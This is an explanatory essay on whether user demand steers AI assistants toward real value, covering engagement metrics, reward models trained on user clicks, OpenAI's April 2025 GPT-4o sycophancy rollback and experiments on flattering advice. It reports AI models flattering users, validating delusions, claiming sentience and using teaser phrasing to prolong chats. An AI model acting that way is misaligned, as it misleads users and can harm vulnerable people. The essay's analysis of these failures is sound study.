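Twitter (now X) used to rank posts by predicting user actions such as replying, sharing and lingering. In its internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a newest-first feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users also preferred the posts this ranking chose. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked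 the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

The ranking kept people on the site longer, but users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the newest-first feed (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24.

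Milli and colleagues then simulated a remedy by re-ranking each person's twenty or so tweets by the answers the person had given (yes, indifferent or no) and keeping the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about as common. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side.

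These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had picked, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Their quick answers about tweets also aren't reflective preferences. Still, the study is fairly direct evidence that time spent and what people say they want can diverge, and that a company that switches from one to the other replaces one set of problems with another.

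In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much less people would use Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers if they had better self-control. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits, which in most cases they couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them until the study ended. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

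The experiment also offered some participants, chosen by a second random draw, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues conclude that these apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them today makes people want them more tomorrow. Poor self-control therefore increases use both directly and through the habits it builds. Taking both effects into account, they estimate that without self-control problems people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%.

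The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, but the 31% figure also depends on a model of how habits build up and fade. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads early in the pandemic, although reweighting the sample to resemble the country made the estimate larger. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits at their own ideal level, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that merely offering limits would have had less effect.

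If 31% of use is unwanted, as estimated, that is enough to mislead a company that counts minutes, but people would still keep more than two thirds of their use. Total time is therefore a rough guide to value, even for some of the most tempting products on a phone. It is a worse guide to whether a particular change was good, because a new feature may add 5% to time spent and all of that increase could be unwanted.

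### When a good answer ends the conversation

Users of an AI assistant usually ask for something, get it and leave, rather than scroll through an endless stream, so impulse has less opportunity to keep them there. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that time spent can diverge from value even when users don't act on impulse, because a product can keep people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for.

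Suppose a user wants help with a tax form, the help is worth 5 units, and each exchange with the assistant takes time worth 1 unit. An assistant that gets it right in one exchange leaves the user 4 units better off. One that needs four exchanges on average to deliver the same help leaves the user only 1 unit better off, but its engagement, measured by messages, is four times as high.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, because people had to try again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, because the advertisements now looked relatively helpful. Bing's executives used both figures to measure progress. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term measures matched the company's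 long-term goals, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose.

Shorter sessions are not necessarily better. A statistics student who asks for finished answers leaves after two minutes, while hints would keep her there for an hour, and on reflection she may prefer the hour. A user who gives up also has a short session. Kohavi and colleagues recommended aiming for fewer searches per session only if the user completes the task, which is hard to determine from a log.

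Some conversations with AI models resemble a feed. *Delusional spirals* are long exchanges in which a chatbot appears to feed a person's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in logs from people who had been through them, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's false claims about its own sentience were also associated with longer conversations. These are correlations among unusual users, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But a company that looked only at length would count these among its most successful conversations.

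### The case for counting return visits

Companies can count return visits instead of time spent. OpenAI defends doing so in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) on the ground that people return to what is useful. This is a good argument, because someone deciding whether to open an assistant again knows how the last visit went and isn't already in the middle of a session. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self makes this decision, so a return visit shows that the user expects to gain from it. After its bug, Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more.

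But a return visit shows only that the expected gain is above zero. The user in the example comes back whether a visit is worth 7 or 1. How much the company can learn from the return depends on the user's outside option. If it's easy to switch to an excellent rival, W is high, and users who still come back must be getting something worth having. But if every assistant has the same fault, users will come back despite it.

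People may also return because the first answer failed. Engineers at Meta trained a program to predict, from an assistant's replies, whether the user would start a new session within six hours. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, combined its scores with other information to choose which versions of the assistant to try on real users. In a test on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the combined method made 75 firm predictions about whether a version would raise or lower engagement over a week. Of these, 58 were right, and none pointed in the wrong direction. (The program's score on its own pointed in the wrong direction 31 times.)

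Meta can predict engagement quite well before any user sees a new version. But Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare", and that the six-hour measure can't show whether a user returned because the assistant helped or because it didn't. They advise against using the score to decide what to launch.

Longer windows avoid some of this, since few people spend a month retrying one question. Counting tasks would be better still. Kohavi and colleagues wrote that they would have used tasks per user if they could have identified tasks well. A company whose product already processes the full text of every conversation is much better placed to identify them than Bing was in 2012.

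Habit is harder to remove from the figures. Allcott and colleagues' participants used their phones less for weeks after the payments ended, so part of anyone's return rate reflects how much they used the product before. Return visits are also not an independent check on time spent. On one content platform, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, and this held for all nine cut-offs used to define "longer", which ranged between 2 and 38 minutes. Better content might explain both the longer sessions and the quicker returns, but so might a stronger habit. More encouragingly, saving items and exploring a topic in depth predicted long-term use, while a high volume of shallow browsing was often misleading.

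Companion chatbots give the clearest reason for caution about treating return visits as a sign of value. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who used Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and found that the heaviest users at the start were the most likely to still be using chatbots at the follow-up. Sustained companionship also predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so some other change in people's lives could explain the pattern. Even so, people can evidently keep returning to a chatbot while their well-being falls, and they may return to companion chatbots more out of loneliness than because they find them useful.

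### Advertising, subscriptions and minutes

The case against engagement grew up around social media, which sells its users' attention to advertisers. Most of the revenue from a subscription depends on whether people renew, and under a flat monthly fee each extra message costs the company computing power and brings in nothing. A company that lives on subscriptions should therefore care less about minutes. (Pay-per-use access works the other way, since the seller earns more from a longer answer.)

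A subscription company may still count minutes, because minutes predict renewal. Netflix, which gets most of its income from members, called watch time "our best indicator of member happiness" in *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025). Its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* later qualified this, saying that "not all hours are created equal". The letter also mentions an internal measure of quality but does not explain how it works. Netflix had a commercial reason for the change, because members who love a show come back more often, which helps to keep them subscribed.

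Economists disagree about whether advertising or subscriptions serve users better. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension that hid most advertisements for one group. That group saw 82% fewer advertisements but spent only 6% more time on the site. People mind advertisements much less than paying, so in simulations based on the experiment, an advertising-funded Facebook had higher engagement than a subscription one and gave users a larger consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay). On this account, engagement is higher under advertising partly because a fee would drive away people who benefit from the product.

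Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, use a theoretical model to reach the opposite conclusion. In the model, some users overestimate how informative advertisements are, the platform targets these users heavily, and welfare is lower under advertising than under subscription. The main difference between the papers is that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold content quality fixed. They use people's responses to prices and advertisements to infer how much users gain. Their result is good evidence that people will tolerate advertising, but it can't settle whether advertising gives a company reason to make its product more habit-forming, because that would change the content.

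Renewal also has problems as a measure of value. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large payment card network to study the months when subscribers' cards were replaced. A subscription then lapses unless the customer actively renews it, and cancellations were much more common in those months. Many people had evidently been paying for something they no longer valued enough to sign up for again. Einav and colleagues estimate that this inertia roughly doubles, on average, the revenue sellers get from a given group of initial subscribers. A company could make renewals more informative by asking subscribers to confirm each one, but it would lose a good deal of money.

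## How AI companies turn user feedback into product changes

Companies can use time spent, return visits and renewals to judge how a whole product is doing, but not to tell which answers to change. AI companies therefore also collect reactions to single answers. ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. ChatGPT also routinely shows two answers and asks the user to pick one, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. It did this millions of times a day, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

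Demand can steer a product only if the company acts on the feedback it collects, as OpenAI does. In April 2025 it launched a version of ChatGPT because users in its tests liked it, then withdrew it within days after other users reacted badly.

### From a click to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company post-trains its models. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals whose relative weights have to be chosen. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles, and whether users like it.

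Users can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so engineers train another model to predict what users would choose. "You are training a language model to copy the users," one person told Schechner and colleagues, and the company can then use the copy to score new answers. In a standard version of this method, each answer gets a score, and the chance that users pick answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the scores a and b:

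P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If three quarters of users pick answer A over answer B, A's score comes out about 1.1 points higher. The score doesn't record why they picked it or how much it mattered to them. If A is a flattering answer that three quarters of users slightly prefer and that badly misleads the other quarter, it still scores about 1.1 points higher. People who care a great deal about an ordinary product can offer to pay more for it, but in this system their clicks count the same as everyone else's.

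The weights matter too. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a café, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The other reward signals together give the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 6. The signal for what users like gives them 5 and 9. If that signal has a weight of w and the others share the rest, the totals are:

Candid answer = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

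Flattering answer = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The candid answer scores 7.4 against 6.6 when w is 0.2, but 6.8 against 7.2 when w is 0.4. The ranking reverses when w passes one third, so several small increases in w can each look harmless but together reverse what the model learns.

Once OpenAI has a candidate model, it runs automated ability and safety tests, and experienced staff talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then gives the model to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Finally, people at the company decide whether to launch it.

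An A/B test is good evidence of what a change causes, because it assigns users to versions at random. But it's a poor check on the training here, because the company uses the same kinds of clicks to train the model and to test it. A model that has learned to win clicks by flattering people will do well on a test that counts clicks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Being friendly or agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic in itself. A definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that exploit "quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" instead of giving better answers. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the April update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

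*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how OpenAI developed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI updated the model every few months. For the April update, engineers made many versions, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The standout was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

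The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company now believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

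Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference affects how much blame the company deserves, but in both accounts the decision-makers gave more weight to good numbers from users than to a warning from their own experts.

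OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat collected other complaints, including a post by someone whose "non technical" sister had noticed the constant validation and found it hard to trust the assistant. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

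The previous version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more or less conceded this in a post that Fortune quoted, which blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose them by going back further. (The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 as the one restored, but this is hard to square with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the previous one.)

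So hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that still flattered them, but less obviously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that the question is still open.

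An A/B test of ordinary size would probably have missed such harm even if HH had caused it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 100,000 users on each version, that would be about 70 people on the old version. If the new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the company could easily dismiss the difference as noise, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The 14 extra people would barely affect the average rating, and some of them might rate the model highly. OpenAI also had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

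### Two demand signals that disagreed

Users' clicks and return visits showed a preference for HH, but users also condemned it publicly. OpenAI acted on each of these demand signals in turn, and it isn't obvious which one represented the market.

If market demand means what the average customer does, it favored HH. People preferred its answers and came back more often, and neither OpenAI's account nor the *Times* investigation mentions customers leaving that weekend. On this reading, demand steered ChatGPT toward flattery, and OpenAI went against that demand after being publicly embarrassed.

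A supporter of the market would reasonably count complaints as part of market demand, since customers have always told sellers what is wrong with their products. By that measure, the market corrected a bad product in about four days, and few regulators could have opened a case in that time. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, who were not a representative sample, and the fix only restored the previous version. This removed the flattery that was easy to mock but left the rest in place for months.

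A supporter of the claim can adopt either reading, but has to choose one before seeing which signal was right. Choosing afterward, and calling the signal that was right "the market", makes the claim impossible to refute.

The disagreement itself has a few plausible explanations. The complainers may simply have been different people from the testers, with less taste for praise. They may also have known something that the testers didn't. A tester saw only their own conversations, in which being called a genius might seem deserved. Once people posted screenshots, everyone could see ChatGPT praising soggy cereal too, and the praise became worthless. If that is what happened, the complaints contained information that no number of separate clicks could have supplied. (Experiments on how much people like flattery are a subject for the next section.)

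Complaints don't consistently favor candor, though. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and many users complained that it was cold. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. A company that followed the loudest complaints would have made its assistant less warm in April, then reversed course in August.

OpenAI's staff based their warning on their judgment of how the model's behaviour compared with a written description of how it should behave, not on user demand. They were right this time, but nobody outside the company knows how often they have objected to versions that turned out fine. The episode is a good reason to take such warnings seriously even when metrics look good, but it doesn't show that experts are usually better judges than users.

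### Whether rivalry strengthened the reliance on clicks

OpenAI's account focuses on changes made for one update, but Schechner and colleagues trace the problem back further. People who worked on GPT-4o told them that OpenAI had trained the model from the start on a distillation of which answers users preferred in side-by-side comparisons, a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". This would help explain why GG was sycophantic before the April update added its new signal.

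Early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. After GPT-4o became the default in May 2024, it produced what one person called a "'wow' bump" in daily users. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

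Strong competition can't fully explain these choices, because OpenAI was comfortably ahead at the time. Its interest in usage figures also began earlier. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why usage would matter. A company with no close rival still wants to grow, and OpenAI also had investors to impress. Even so, OpenAI closely followed the results of LM Arena, where rival companies' models compete.

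Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He also wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

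OpenAI had used the same label, "code orange", in the spring, when it put more resources into dealing with sycophancy. The October target is much easier to measure than sycophancy. A company can reach the target by winning new customers or by getting occasional users to return every day. Making the assistant more useful can achieve either, and so can making it more flattering.

In November, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, which ranks models by users' side-by-side choices. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, he called for "better use of user signals" in a memo to staff and gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". This is fairly direct evidence that users' choices influence the company's priorities.

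Newsday reported that Altman's memo also called for making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, qualities that users notice quickly and have every reason to want. He also wanted more personalization, meaning that the assistant would draw more on what it knows about each user. Turley put this more gently in public, writing in a thread quoted in Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) that the company would make ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal".

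Altman believed that OpenAI had already dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing. The memo therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT became more sycophantic again, but it does show that OpenAI turned first to user signals when it was worried. The same week, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, the next model, before its release.

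### Tests that can stop a launch

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the staff who thought the HH update seemed off could have stopped its launch.

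Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since it has little reason to announce that it called off a launch. Its tests also came late. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Customers couldn't see which company tested for sycophancy, so they put little pressure on OpenAI to catch up.

The results of such testing are encouraging, though the available figures are for older models. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's finding that sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

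Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a company passage that the software developer Willison quotes. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Users can rarely check an answer on these topics and may badly want agreement, so a thumbs-up would be particularly weak evidence of good advice. It therefore helps that Anthropic looked at what Claude wrote instead of how users rated it.

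OpenAI has also reduced some habits that tend to prolong conversations. In March 2026 it updated one of its models to use less "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound, such as cliffhangers like "You'll never believe…" that invite the user to send another message. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that a new default model in May asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. A company that only wanted longer sessions would be unlikely to make these changes. But the May model also drew more on past chats, uploaded files and, if connected, the user's email. OpenAI had said after the April episode that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

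PCWPlus reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong, while keeping it helpful and empathetic. In September, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* noted that some users considered the flattery as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M had found that chatbots would repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, if a user pushed back enough times. By November, the University of Cincinnati was saying that AI companies had made substantial changes since that study, according to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

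### Settings and written principles

Companies can also respond to disagreement among users by offering more than one personality. ChatGPT's users can now choose among several, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This gives the company better evidence than a thumbs-up does, because someone who picks "candid" in a settings menu is choosing calmly rather than reacting to a compliment they have just received. But a person who picks "friendly" may want a warm tone and still want to hear about the mistake in their tax return, so the setting works only if the company can train a model to be warm without making it more agreeable.

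OpenAI also has a public document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the document commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment depends mostly on what counts as "non-beneficial", and session length doesn't measure whether the time benefited the user.

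The Spec lets a model adjust its tone to hints about what the user likes, but sets truthfulness and objectivity as firmer defaults, which the model should drop only when a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. In effect, revealed preferences can change how warm an answer is but not its facts. This distinction is sensible and would rule out much of what HH did.

The Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI launched HH, as Fortune pointed out the same week. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, while the A/B test results clearly favored the sycophantic model. In March 2026, the company released a set of tests that covers as much of the Spec as possible. OpenAI says its models still don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach them unintended behaviour.

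There is a good case that a principle such as "don't flatter users" is a product of the market rather than a correction to it. Customers complained about flattery, the press took up the complaints, and bereaved families sued. A company that wants people to trust its assistant with their work has commercial reasons to promise candor. OpenAI also revises the Spec in response to public feedback, so it partly reflects what people say they want when they consider the question in general. On this view, the Spec is another way for OpenAI to listen to customers, and arguably a better one than counting clicks.

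The two views make different predictions only when keeping to a principle hurts the company. If usage fell, OpenAI could keep its assistant candid, using the principle to correct demand, or it could follow demand by relaxing the principle until usage recovered.

The months after GPT-5's release come closest to a test, and the result was mixed. The model was less flattering and better at handling delusional thinking, but users found it cold, and by October Turley thought it wasn't connecting with them. That month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. The company let users choose among personalities and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. It also said in October that it had cut by 65% the share of answers that fell short of its mental health guidelines. OpenAI did not relax how the model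 treats people in distress, where the possible harm was gravest and lawsuits had already begun, but it agreed to restore warmth, which far more of its customers would notice.

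## Whether users can judge the quality of an AI system

Demand can reward a quality only if enough buyers can detect it, so the argument for market steering depends on its third premise, that users can judge how good an AI product is. Customers noticed within days that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced, but very few could have noticed that it was also better at handling delusional thinking.

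### Qualities that buyers can check before use, after use or never

Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can check them. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished *search qualities*, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from *experience qualities*, which a buyer can judge only by using the product. A coat's colour is a search quality, and the taste of a tin of tuna is an experience quality. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence qualities* in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A buyer can't judge these at reasonable cost even after using the product. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient recovers in the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased. A product that people buy mainly for such qualities is a *credence good*.

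An AI assistant has all three kinds of quality. Anyone can look up its price and message limits. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out in a minute whether it works. But someone who asks what a blood test means may never learn whether the explanation was right, what it left out, or whether an advertiser influenced it. The category also depends on the user, since a doctor could quickly check the same explanation.

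Some credence qualities become apparent eventually. A tenant whose assistant misread a lease may find out in a dispute three years later. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, and the tenant may not remember where the advice came from.

AI makes one traditional protection, the second opinion, much cheaper. A patient who doubts a surgeon can pay to consult another, while a user who doubts one assistant can ask another for almost nothing. This helps when the two assistants make different mistakes. If companies have trained both on similar feedback, however, the assistants may share a fault, and their agreement will then reassure the user without being strong evidence that the answer is right.

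### How good products can leave a market

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

The same reasoning applies to a made-up market in AI legal assistants. Suppose equal numbers of three kinds are on sale:

| Assistant | Monthly cost to its maker, per user | Monthly worth to a user |
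|---|---|---|
| Careful | $30 | $40 |
| Middling | $18 | $24 |
| Careless | $6 | $8 |

If users could tell the three assistants apart, all three would sell at a profit. Since they can't, they will pay only what an assistant is worth on average, $24. At that price, the maker of the careful assistant would lose $6 a month on each user, so it withdraws. The remaining two are worth $16 on average, which is less than the middling assistant costs to provide, so its maker withdraws too. Only the careless assistant is left, at a price between $6 and $8. Yet many users would gladly have paid $35 for the careful assistant, and its maker would have accepted that price.

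Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, AI companies choose how good to make their product, and they don't always know how good it is (OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before April 2025). Most users also pay nothing, so the price can't fall. But a similar problem affects how much effort companies put into quality. If careful legal answers cost more to produce and bring no more users back, a company that provides them spends money its rivals save.

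Markets have ways of dealing with this, and Akerlof listed several himself, including brand names, guarantees and licensing.

Reputation works if buyers eventually find out about quality and tell each other. It therefore works well for experience qualities, which buyers can judge after using a product. For credence qualities, which they can't judge even then, reputation mostly reflects how good the product seemed. Reputation can also carry over from one kind to the other, so that users trust a company on leases because it is known for excellent code. That trust may be justified if the company is careful about everything, but users can't check whether it is.

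A warranty can separate good sellers from bad ones because it costs bad sellers more. Suppose an assistant that users believe to be careful sells for $40 a month, and its maker promises $500 for every serious mistake. A careful assistant costs $30 a user to provide and makes such a mistake for 1% of users each month, so the warranty costs $5 a user and leaves a profit of $5. A careless assistant costs only $6 a user to provide but makes such a mistake for 10% of users. If its maker offered the same warranty, it would pay out $50 a user and lose $16, so it has no reason to offer one. But if users discover only one mistake in ten, the careless maker would pay out just $5 a user and earn $29. The warranty therefore doesn't help users identify assistants that make mistakes they don't notice.

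Outside testing can work even when users can't judge quality themselves, but only if the testers can judge it and buyers hear about the results and act on them.

### Where buyers can check, and demand has delivered

Price is the easiest thing to compare, and it has fallen fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

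The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology lower the price. Their data can't separate the effects of competition and technology, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One commenter on the article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall. Still, only a very large correction would make a 13-fold annual fall disappointing. The more important limit here is that the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, where testers can mark every answer right or wrong.

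Business customers have also moved quickly to cheaper products. In November 2026, the news site The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* had already noted that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. It concluded that leading companies would have to keep improving or offer something else, such as better integration with other software. The committee chairs were worried about security. This is harder for a company to judge than speed or accuracy, which it can measure in an afternoon, because a hidden vulnerability could go unnoticed for years.

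Code is probably the best example of a product that buyers can check, because they can run it. But code that runs may still be hard to maintain or break something elsewhere. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test for these problems. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark grades an agent's work using tests the agent hasn't seen and a maintainer's written criteria for correct behaviour, style and the project's conventions. The grade is meant to reflect whether the maintainer would accept the change. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and the following month Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

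That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the trend supports the market argument. Once most models could write working code, a company selling to programmers had a reason to measure whether the code was also good, and it could do so because some of its customers can tell the difference. A shop owner who asks an assistant to build a booking site sees only that the site takes bookings. Whether it also leaks customers' addresses is a credence quality for the owner, who may still benefit if experts buy the same model and insist on secure code.

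### Advice that takes the user's side

The customers for personal advice often include no experts who could insist on quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 American participants in total, on how people respond to an assistant that takes their side in a conflict.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In each case, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. The first experiment, with 804 people, also compared a warm tone with a machine-like one. In the second, with 801, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human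 had written the reply and others that an AI had.

In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their life and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues randomly instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

People who got the flattering replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28%, 21% and 10%. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

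People preferred the flattering version even though it left them less willing to mend a quarrel. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, their trust in the model's competence 6 to 8% higher, and their trust in its integrity 6 to 9% higher. A company that tested the two versions on ratings and return visits would have chosen the flattering one.

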